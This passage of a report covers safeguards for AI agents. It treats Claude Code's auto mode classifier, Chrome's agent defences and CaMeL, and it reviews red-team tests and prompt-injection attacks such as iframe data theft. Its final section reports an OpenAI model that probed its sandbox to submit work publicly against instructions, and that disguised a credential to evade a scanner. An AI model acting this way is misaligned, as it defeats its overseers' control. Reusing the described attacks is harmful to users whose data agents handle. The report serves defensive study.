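6. **Fallback.** After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In automated runs with no user present, it ends the process.

The classifier is instructed to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of branches (parallel versions of the code), and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. More than twenty default rules cover what to block, such as destroying data, disabling security logs, scanning for passwords and skipping a review that protects shared systems. By default, the only trusted place is the code repository the user is working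 in, but companies can add their own servers and services.

The classifier has to assess what an action will do, not just how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents.

Anthropic gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes tool results because attackers plant instructions in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send a list of passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it does receive the command to send the passwords, which the user did not ask for in any message. Google also uses a separate model to check its browser agent's actions.

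Because the classifier doesn't see tool results, it cannot determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked up that ID or made it up. When Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs, adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

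A separate probe screens tool results before they reach the agent. If a web page or file looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe attaches a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. Anthropic writes that a successful attack must evade this probe, redirect the agent and then get past the classifier. But because the probe only warns, an attack it detects could still succeed if the agent ignored the warning.

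Auto mode needs extra checks when an agent hands part of its work to another, called a subagent. The subagent receives the main agent's instructions as though a user had written them, so any task would look authorised. The classifier checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with what the user asked for. It checks again when the subagent finishes, in case the subagent was hijacked by something it read. If the second check finds a problem, auto mode adds a warning to the results but does not discard them.

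### The results of March 2026

Anthropic tested the complete check on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage releases about 810 of the roughly 850 harmless calls that the fast filter alone would block, but it also releases five or six of the 52 overeager actions.

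At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 calls has about a 55% chance of at least one needless block if the errors are independent. Anthropic accepts this because the agent usually needs just one retry after a needless block.

The false-negative rate of 17% is much less certain, with a wide interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used the same overeager actions to tune the fast filter and choose the classifier's inputs, so the 17% is probably somewhat optimistic.

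In the first outside test, auto mode had a much worse false-negative rate, 81%, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 prompts for software operations tasks. Each prompt made the user's goal clear but left open which items the agent could touch, how far the effects might reach or how risky the action was.

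Ji and colleagues deliberately chose requests with unclear limits, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work, so the 81% rate does not estimate how often auto mode fails in daily use. It is still consistent with Anthropic's finding that the classifier usually recognises a danger and then misjudges whether the user has consented to it.

Ji and colleagues also found a gap in the design. The classifier never checks edits inside the project folder, and many of the risky changes were edits of this kind. Version control lets the user undo such an edit, but not necessarily its effects. If another program reads the edited settings file and shuts down a server as a result, restoring the old file will not undo the outage.

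*Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for agents, tested auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic has not released auto mode's source code. Auto mode blocked some calls when the instruction to make them was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, but allowed every call tested when the same instruction was in the user's message. This is broadly what Anthropic intended, since a direct request counts as authorisation. It also means that auto mode offers little protection to users who request something dangerous themselves, perhaps by pasting in instructions they have not read.

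By August 2026, Anthropic had added "hard denies", a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for them. These include sending code or secrets outside the company. To do so anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### Auto mode against human reviewers

In March Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who skipped permission checks but arguably worse for people who carefully approved every action. It then tested how carefully people review actions before approving them.

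Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the vendor was measuring.

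The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped six that auto mode allowed. Subtraction gives 137 commands that both stopped and 110 that neither did.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
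| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding this kind of human review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%, for a total of 943. If six prompts in a thousand were dangerous, reviewers would have to answer about 29,000 prompts, nearly all of them harmless, for each extra dangerous command they stopped.

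The testers caught only 5% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of six. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous, so a company cannot assume that a tired reviewer will catch what the classifier misses.

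A careful reviewer who caught half of the 116 missed commands would raise the combined share to about 94%. The study does not show whether a developer could stay that careful, but the testers did not. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Asking people less often, and only about actions with serious consequences, would probably help, though Anthropic did not test this.

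The testers were also not working on their own code. A developer whose own customer database is at risk has more reason to read a command before approving it. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual, and it is unclear which effect was larger. Anthropic's account also omits how many different commands the vendor used. If the vendor reused a small set, auto mode's 89% is based on far fewer than 1,053 separate judgements.

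The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked. That number matters because a check that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% dates from March, and the company has changed the classifier since then.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to such analysis and had a model grade the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

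This comparison is weaker than the controlled study. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, and auto mode would be slightly worse. Ruling this out requires knowing the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

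### Attacks on auto mode

Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks along with advice, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. For example, the classifier's input now includes whether a code repository is public or private, because an upload that is routine in a private repository may be a leak in a public one.

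Apollo then tested the new version of auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including the ones Apollo had shared, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure slightly overstates the improvement, because Anthropic had already seen some of the attacks. If the miss rate on the unseen set also started at 12%, it fell to just under 8% (0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%). That is still a real improvement, and it is more convincing than one measured on familiar attacks. Neither figure predicts failures in ordinary work, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

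Anthropic commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to test three Claude models in auto mode against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against every model, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded.

The 720 attempts are much weaker evidence than 720 independent tests would be, because they consist of 72 scenarios run ten times each. Each run of a scenario repeats the same attack with the same planted text, so an attack that fails once will probably fail again. Repetition can reveal attacks that work only occasionally, but it doesn't test new kinds of attack. If all 720 attempts were independent, testers could be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent trials, and the limit would be about 4%. The actual limit is somewhere between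 the two, and it applies only to attacks like those in the test.

The test also provides little evidence about auto mode itself. With permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% of attack attempts on Anthropic's latest models succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, that is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The models' own resistance probably explains most of the result. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a determined attacker would adapt them to auto mode.

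OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in the same test. In the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 42 of 720 attack attempts succeeded (5.83%). Those successes could come from as few as five scenarios in which the attack worked nearly every time. OpenAI released a new version of that mode shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison may already have been out of date.

Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, he reported that Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, claimed to have found a successful attack on auto mode (Willison, 2026).

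Anthropic ran or paid for most of the tests that favour auto mode, and it chose which results to publish. In April it had itself complained that companies across the industry test their agents by their own methods and that nobody independently verifies the results. Apollo's unseen attacks and the vendor's records reduce this problem but don't remove it. Outsiders would need the prompts, the commands and the session data to repeat the work.

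### From an option to the default

Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already set a different default kept their setting.

Anthropic's standard for this decision was whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. It published no maximum acceptable rate of harm. A relative standard makes sense when the alternative is habitual approval or no checks at all, but it is weaker for users who review carefully. It also sets no limit on total harm if agents do far more work. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) on Anthropic's blog.

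Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that customers depend on). People at the three companies Vorwerck interviewed also review some actions themselves. At the payroll company Gusto, an engineer leaves auto mode for work on production systems and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, an engineer reads the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic selected these customers, so they are weak evidence about typical users, but the actions they review are ones where a mistake is hard to undo.

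Gusto also found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one block. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that auto mode works without slowing down legitimate tasks, but false positives alone could produce the same figure. At the March false-positive rate, 10% of sessions would contain a needless block if each had about 26 calls, even if no agent ever tried anything dangerous. Gusto would have to sort its blocks into justified and needless ones to test Vorwerck's claim.

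Anthropic also uses automatic checks on its own research and engineering agents. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how well they oversee such agents. In August 2026, a monitor checked more than a billion decisions by these agents and blocked about one in 47,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A second system reviewed the records afterwards, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to people.

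Business Today does not say whether the monitor is auto mode. In March, auto mode blocked about one harmless call in 250, so the two figures probably describe different checks or count different things. The monitor could also block few actions and still miss many harmful ones. Anthropic has separately disclosed four cybersecurity incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

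On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email the administrators of Enterprise customers before changing their default. The change already went further in Claude Code, where, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onwards. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, confirms this and lists exceptions that still start with manual approval, including automated runs without a user, agents that developers build with Anthropic's toolkit, and the configuration for American health-privacy law.

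Anthropic has published safety data only from Claude Code, though it says it used the findings to strengthen auto mode across its products. In its other apps, an agent may send emails or submit expense claims, which the user often cannot undo. The classifier also needs different information there, such as whether a new bank account really belongs to the hotel being paid. A miss rate for dangerous shell commands is therefore poor evidence of how often auto mode would allow a wrong payment.

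## Google: limits built into the browser around an agent

Anthropic's auto mode checks an agent's actions one at a time. Google has a similar check for the agent in its Chrome browser and also restricts which websites the agent can use during a task.

### Three principles and two kinds of defence

Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents*, set out three principles:

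- An agent has defined human controllers. The system can distinguish their instructions from other text, and it asks them before critical or irreversible actions.
- An agent has limited powers, which fit its purpose and the current request. It cannot extend them itself, and users can inspect and revoke them.
- People can observe an agent's actions and, where feasible, its planning. Developers log what the agent received and did, and record which actions only read data and which change something.

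Limited powers go further here than ordinary least privilege, because the agent's permissions change from one request to the next. An agent that can delete files would lose that ability while it helps with creative writing.

Díaz and colleagues want to prevent two kinds of harm, which they call rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. They see two ways to do it and consider neither sufficient alone.

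Developers can write fixed rules into software outside the model. This software intercepts each action and allows it, blocks it or asks the user. For example, it might block any purchase over $500 and require confirmation for purchases between $100 and $500. Such rules are easy to test, and they hold even when an attacker has taken over the model. But they take little account of context. A user who says "summarise this and send it to Ana" wants the agent to read a document and then send an email, but the same actions would be theft if an instruction hidden in the document caused them. The spending rule would also let through a $90 purchase that nobody asked for.

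Alternatively, developers can use a model to judge whether an action or a piece of text looks dangerous. A model can take context into account, but new attacks can fool it, and nobody can reliably predict when it will fail. Díaz and colleagues therefore combine fixed rules, which limit the worst damage, with models, which are meant to catch harm that the rules allow.

The paper describes an aim more than a product. Willison's *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025) points out that Google calls it "our aspirational framework". *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on Shostack + Friends Blog, describes the paper as useful but asks for a clearer division of work between Google and the companies that build on its models. The post also objects to the word "alignment". If a travel company uses Gemini, Google's family of models, to sell someone a ticket, the agent could be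 aligned with the traveller, the travel company or Google. For Chrome, Google later chose the user's stated goal as the standard.

### Why an agent can undo the same-origin policy

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents a script (a program that a web page runs in the browser) from reading or changing content that belongs to another origin. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as HTTPS), host name and port number, so the same host counts as two origins if reached over both HTTP and HTTPS. The policy prevents a malicious page from reading a bank account open in another tab, even if the malicious page displays the bank's site in an iframe, a frame that shows one page within another.

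Chrome's Site Isolation adds a further barrier by running pages from different websites in separate processes, each with its own memory. A malicious page that exploits a bug in the browser's page-handling code still has no direct access to the bank's data.

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people, who can copy an account number from their bank's site and paste it into any other. Like a person, an agent can read a page on one site and type what it read into a form on another. An attacker whose script cannot reach the bank can therefore plant text that gets the agent to fetch the data instead.

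Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, describe how this could happen. The user visits an attacker's page that contains the bank's site in an iframe. The page also contains an instruction to include the frame in any summary and to enter the summary in a form. When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads the frame and fills in the form, which automatically sends the summary to the attacker. The attack works only if the bank lets other sites frame its pages and if its login cookies work inside such a frame. A malicious advertisement can also use the attack in reverse, to steal from the page around it.

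If the agent has this kind of access, the same-origin policy protects the user only as well as the agent resists prompt injection. Banning all movement of data between sites would fix this, but it would also prevent the agent from taking a list of ingredients from a recipe site and ordering them from a grocer.

### A shopping task inside Chrome

Google's design tries to allow the grocery order and prevent the theft. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), published in December 2025 on behalf of Chrome's security team, explains the design using the example of T-shirt shopping. Suppose a user with webmail open in another tab asks the agent to buy a plain blue T-shirt in medium for under $30 from a particular shop. A customer review on the shop's site contains a hidden instruction to copy the user's latest email into the review form.

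The **planner** is a Gemini model that reads the request and the page and chooses each step. Google has trained it on known attacks and uses spotlighting, a technique that directs it to prefer the user's instructions to anything on the page. Parker accepts that a model that reads untrusted pages remains vulnerable, so the rest of the design has to work even when the review has misled the planner.

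**Origin sets.** When the planner proposes a website, a gating function decides whether that origin is relevant to the task. The full design has two sets of permitted origins. The shop goes into the read-writable set, so the agent can read its pages, click and type. A size guide on the manufacturer's site goes into the read-only set, so the agent can read it but not enter anything. Webmail is in neither set, so Chrome does not pass its content to the model. Chrome also withholds any advertisement that the shop's page loads from an unrelated origin.

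The gating function does not see web content, so text in the review cannot reach it directly. If the planner follows the review's instructions and requests access to webmail, a variant of the critic described below determines whether email is relevant to buying a T-shirt. The browser can enforce the sets strictly, but a model helps determine what belongs in them. If that model wrongly admitted webmail, the browser would allow access to it.

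A URL can itself leak information. The review might lead the planner to open a page on the attacker's site whose URL ends with the user's home address, and the attacker's server would receive that home address as part of the request. A fixed check therefore allows URLs written by the model only if they are known public ones.

**The injection classifier.** Another model checks every page the agent sees for instructions aimed at the agent. It runs alongside the planner and blocks actions based on text it identifies as a deliberate attack. If it recognises the review as an attack, the agent doesn't act on it.

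**The User Alignment Critic.** Suppose the classifier misses the review and the planner proposes pasting text into the review form. The critic, a separate model built with Gemini, compares this action with the user's goal and should reject it, because writing a review does not help to buy a T-shirt. The critic sees only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered text. After a rejection, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

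**Confirmations.** Chrome asks the user before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking or medical information. It also asks before signing in with a password from Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to stored passwords. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential step. In the T-shirt example, it stops at the payment page and asks the user to finish. The user can see its earlier steps in a work log and take over at any point.

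The critic's isolation also prevents it from catching some deceptions. Suppose the review contains no command but falsely claims that the cheaper shirts shrink in the wash, and the agent adds one for $29. The shop is in the permitted set, the address is ordinary, and adding a blue T-shirt to the cart serves the user's goal. Because the critic never saw the review, it can't detect that the planner relied on a false claim. Only the user could catch this at the payment page, and probably only by comparing prices again.

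Origin sets also help less when private data and the attacker's text are on the same site. If the user asks the agent to answer an email, webmail has to be in the read-writable set, and the attacker's message is in the same inbox as the user's private mail. Protection then depends mostly on the critic, the classifier and the confirmations.

Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explains that it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how users' tasks interacted with the limits, but does not explain how this version treats a page that the agent only needs to read, such as the size guide. If Chrome leaves reading unrestricted, the model may receive unrelated frames and advertisements. If Chrome adds the page to the read-writable set, the agent could type private data into it. Either choice loses some of the intended protection. *Future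 Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google piece from August about Chrome for companies, describes limiting agents to relevant origins but does not mention a read-only set, so it is unclear whether Google has added one.

### CaMeL, and why Chrome borrows only part of it

Parker credits part of the critic's design to CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind. CaMeL is designed to stop planted text from determining an agent's actions, even if the text misleads a model. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains how the system grew out of the dual-LLM pattern, his own idea from 2023.

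That pattern uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by label, so it can give an order such as "display summary 1" without reading the summary.

DeepMind's researchers found a flaw in this design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can alter the notes could get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant would then send the attacker the document even though it followed the correct steps.

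CaMeL closes this gap by tracking data in addition to keeping planning separate. The privileged model first turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it. Because the model writes the program from the request alone, nothing in the notes can add a step.

A custom interpreter then runs the program. It gives each value tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. An address extracted from the notes keeps the notes' tag. Before the system sends the email, a policy written in code checks the recipient. If the user already trusts the address, the system sends the email. Otherwise, it can ask the user.

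*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which can only permit or forbid email as a whole. If the sandbox permits email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send secrets in a plausible-looking message. CaMeL can permit email to one address and refuse it to another.

The revised version of DeepMind's paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), reports results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email, banking and travel bookings, with planted attacks. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system, or about one-twelfth fewer tasks. That seems a modest loss for an agent with access to a bank account, though the average may hide much larger losses on some kinds of task.

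The guarantee covers what the agent does with tools and data, but not whether its text is true. If a malicious email causes the quarantined model to summarise it falsely, and the summary only goes to the user, no policy is broken. The guarantee also doesn't cover all side channels, which are indirect signals from which an attacker can infer private data. For example, the number of times a program fetches an image could reveal a secret number. *Operationalizing CaMeL* also objects to Python on practical grounds, because the language's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

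CaMeL also needs people to write and maintain its policies. DeepMind's researchers concede that this is a burden and that there is a risk of approval fatigue. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, but he worries about any system that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

Chrome cannot easily adopt CaMeL's whole design. A shopping agent has to look at the shop's page to find the right button or learn that medium is out of stock, so it cannot write its complete program in advance. Google instead lets the planner read the page and isolates the critic. This is weaker than CaMeL, where text in the notes cannot add a step to the program. Text on a web page can change the steps that Chrome's planner proposes, and the critic has to recognise the bad ones. CaMeL's guarantee and its 77% figure therefore do not apply to Chrome.

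Strict tracking would also be awkward on a shopping site, because the product name, price and delivery date all come from pages that the shop or its customers wrote. If the agent had to ask the user about every action based on such data, it would interrupt them at almost every step.

### What outside researchers found in agentic browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven products in late January and early February 2026: Brave Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox with Claude as its assistant, and Perplexity's Comet. They used their own test pages and no real users' data.

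The researchers carried out a complete cross-origin data theft on one product, ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, so it would work on them if a prompt injection succeeded. The researchers did not show that one would succeed against Chrome's defences. In some of the browsers, agents could also read text that the page masks, such as passwords. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access, which made the browsers more secure but limited what the agents could do.

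The result for Chrome is what one would expect if the browser did not yet filter everything the agent could read, although Roesner and Kohlbrenner do not connect it with the missing read-only set. Microsoft, which makes one of the more restrictive products, partly funded their work, but they published their test pages so that others can repeat the tests.

The researchers gave every company more than 60 days' notice before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack, and Anthropic had not replied by April. The researchers list Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied.

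OpenAI's reason makes sense for a company that has to sort many reports, but it is a poor way to judge a design. A successful injection shows that one piece of text worked on one version of a model. The developer can train the next version to ignore that text, but the agent will still have access to other origins until somebody changes the browser.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often such attacks succeed, but did not test Chrome. In each run, an agent handled private information on one imitation website, such as a pharmacy, and then visited another, such as a discussion forum, that contained a planted instruction to reveal that information. They counted a run as a violation only if the agent wrote the exact targeted data into the second site, so partial or reworded leaks did not count.

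Their results for ChatGPT Atlas add up to 99 violations in 150 runs. On imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controlled the whole page, 29 of 30 runs failed, compared with 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post a comment or an issue. Comet leaked in 100 of 150 runs when it used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chrome's agent has defences that Comet lacks, so Comet's rate is not an estimate of Chrome's, but it suggests that Google is right not to rely on the model alone.

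Data can also cross origins without an attacker. Wang and colleagues asked BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on the same page. The page contained a frame from another origin, and the agent copied private data from the frame into the text box in every run. The researchers saw no such leaks when the two sites were on separate pages and neither contained planted text.

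Their remedy, SOPGuard, tracks data much as CaMeL does. It labels data with its origin and keeps the label when the agent summarises or combines the data. If the agent tries to write the data to a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. This reduced the measured violation rate to zero and increased running time by 2% to 6%. SOPGuard is also more precise than Chrome's origin sets. If a task requires both webmail and a shop, Chrome's sets would let data pass from any email to the shop, while SOPGuard would ask about each transfer.

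The zero result holds only if users refuse the harmful transfers. SOPGuard would also request approval for harmless ones, such as moving ingredients from a recipe site to a grocer. Users could tire of these requests and start approving them without checking, so much of the leakage could continue in practice.

### From a paid preview to company accounts

In January 2026, Google released auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome. According to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*, it was available only to subscribers of two paid plans in the United States. Jacobs reported in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that the cheaper plan allowed 20 tasks a day and the more expensive one 200. Such limits reduce the total harm a new product can do, though they probably also reduce Google's costs.

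Jacobs also reported that Chrome streams the agent's page interactions to Google's servers, where Gemini processes them. The origin sets therefore matter for privacy too, because Chrome does not need to send Google the content of pages it withholds from the model.

Google widened access within months. In July it connected Chrome to Gemini Spark, another of its agents. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) reported that Spark can use a person's signed-in accounts and saved credentials with permission, but still needs approval for sensitive actions. Auto browse reached Chrome for Android in August, according to Android Central's *Gemini's browsing takeover is rolling out in Chrome for Android*. It reached paying subscribers in India in October. *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* (Kanchwala) noted Google's warning that web pages can contain instructions meant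 to manipulate agents.

Google announced auto browse for business customers later, in April, starting with users of its Workspace office software in the United States, as Sibnet.ru's *Google превратит Chrome в «автоматический браузер»* reported. In May, Google's help page for administrators, *Gemini in Chrome*, still listed auto browse as unavailable to accounts managed by an organisation. According to the page, administrators can switch the feature on or off and list the addresses where it may or may not act.

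These lists are fixed rules in Díaz and colleagues' sense. A company could allow its expense system and block its payroll system, and the block would apply even if a model classified payroll as relevant. However, someone has to keep the lists current, and a permitted site can still contain a forged invoice.

Berschadski also describes Chrome Enterprise Premium, a paid service that applies a company's rules against data leaks to agents as well as employees. If employees may not open or export certain data, their agents may not either. Chrome's history marks the background pages that an agent visited, which makes mistakes easier to trace. In one of Berschadski's examples, an agent would sign in to several billing sites, download the invoices and reconcile them.

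Google's descriptions of the confirmation step have become firmer. In December 2025, Parker wrote that the agent would try to pause before sensitive actions and that Google was still improving the accuracy of these checks. Berschadski writes that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. Google may have strengthened the mechanism in between, but Berschadski doesn't describe such a change. A company planning to rely on the approval step should test it first, for example with payment buttons that have unusual labels.

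### Testing on a copy of the web

Google tests auto browse on simulated websites. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of them in an isolated environment. Testing on real sites is unreliable because pages keep changing, and an agent's mistakes there could do real harm.

The agent must not detect that it is in a test. When Google instructed the agent to visit an address that obviously belonged to a test environment, the model treated it as suspicious. In the current system, the agent can enter the real address of a well-known site. Software intercepts the request, returns an imitation page and creates a security certificate that the test browser accepts, so no warning appears.

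Other agents build most of this web. A person describes what a user should be able to do, such as filter products, apply a coupon and check out. One agent then writes the specification, another builds the site, and several critics click through it and report faults. Each test starts from a clean copy, so an earlier purchase cannot affect the next run.

For security tests, Google can plant instructions in visible text, images or the labels that screen readers use, at any step of a task. Parker had already described automated attacks that use language models to produce variations on examples by security researchers. The tests prioritize text that many people could encounter, such as social media posts and advertisements, and attacks that cause lasting harm, such as payments or stolen credentials.

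This addresses several of the problems that Schmidt Sciences wants test environments to solve, particularly safety and reproducibility. Showing that the results hold on the real web is harder, because agents that generate thousands of shops may repeat the same few layouts, and attackers will look for pages unlike any of them.

Google measures the attack success rate in these tests to see whether a change to Chrome has made the agent easier or harder to attack. It does not appear to have published that rate for auto browse with all its defences running. Parker and Berschadski give no figures, and neither says how high the rate would have to be for Google to delay or withdraw a release.

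Failure rates for the separate defences would not be enough to determine how often attacks succeed. Suppose the injection classifier misses 10% of planted instructions, the planner follows 10% of those, and the critic approves 10% of the resulting harmful actions. If the failures are independent, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. But an attack that gets past the classifier and the planner is probably better than average. If the critic approves half of the harmful actions from such attacks, the rate is one in 200. Hiding the page from the critic should make shared failures less likely, but only a test of the complete system can show by how much.

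Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the agent's security boundaries. This gives them a reason to report flaws, but the number of reports depends on how many people look and how hard they try. The bounty therefore cannot replace a published attack success rate, with a description of the attacks and the version of Chrome that Google tested.

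## OpenAI: a long-running model withdrawn from internal use and returned

Auto mode and Chrome's critic mostly decide whether to allow an agent's next action. In 2026 OpenAI gave employees a model that could work alone for very long periods, and found that checks on single actions no longer kept it within its limits. The company withdrew the model, changed the safeguards, then restored access.

### What OpenAI proposed in 2023

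OpenAI had anticipated some of the trouble. In December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, proposed seven practices for the companies that build agents and the people who use them:

- Test whether the agent is reliable enough for the task, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
- Restrict what it can do, and require a person's approval for high-stakes actions.
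- Give it cautious defaults, such as asking when the user's wishes are unclear.
- Show the user its actions and reasoning.
- Have a second AI system monitor it.
- Make it possible to trace the agent to a responsible person.
- Make sure that people can always shut it down, along with any agents it has started.

Shavit and colleagues listed open questions for every practice. They doubted that existing sandboxes could contain highly capable agents, and asked how to test a sandbox without risking a real escape. They expected fixed restrictions to become less effective as agents improved, because an agent might, for example, persuade a person to take the forbidden step for it. They also asked which failures no test could reasonably find in advance.

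The 2026 case tested every practice except tracing. OpenAI's evaluations missed important failures, the sandbox failed to contain the model, and the model continued when a more cautious one would have asked. But OpenAI could still withdraw it from use.

### Failures that the evaluations had missed

OpenAI designed the model for general use and for very long tasks, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). About two months earlier, the company announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Employees used the model on a limited scale and under monitoring. OpenAI does not say how many employees used it or describe their work.

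When a sandbox blocked earlier models, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way out.

One escape happened during an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model being evaluated found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the small model. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It instead followed the contest's instructions, which are to submit through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then submitted its work to the public project.

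OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea. Six successive record entries, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which found the submission while Prime Intellect was testing the model on the same contest.

In another case, the model had to solve a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner detected a login credential in the first attempt and blocked it, so the model disguised the credential. It told the user, and stated in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

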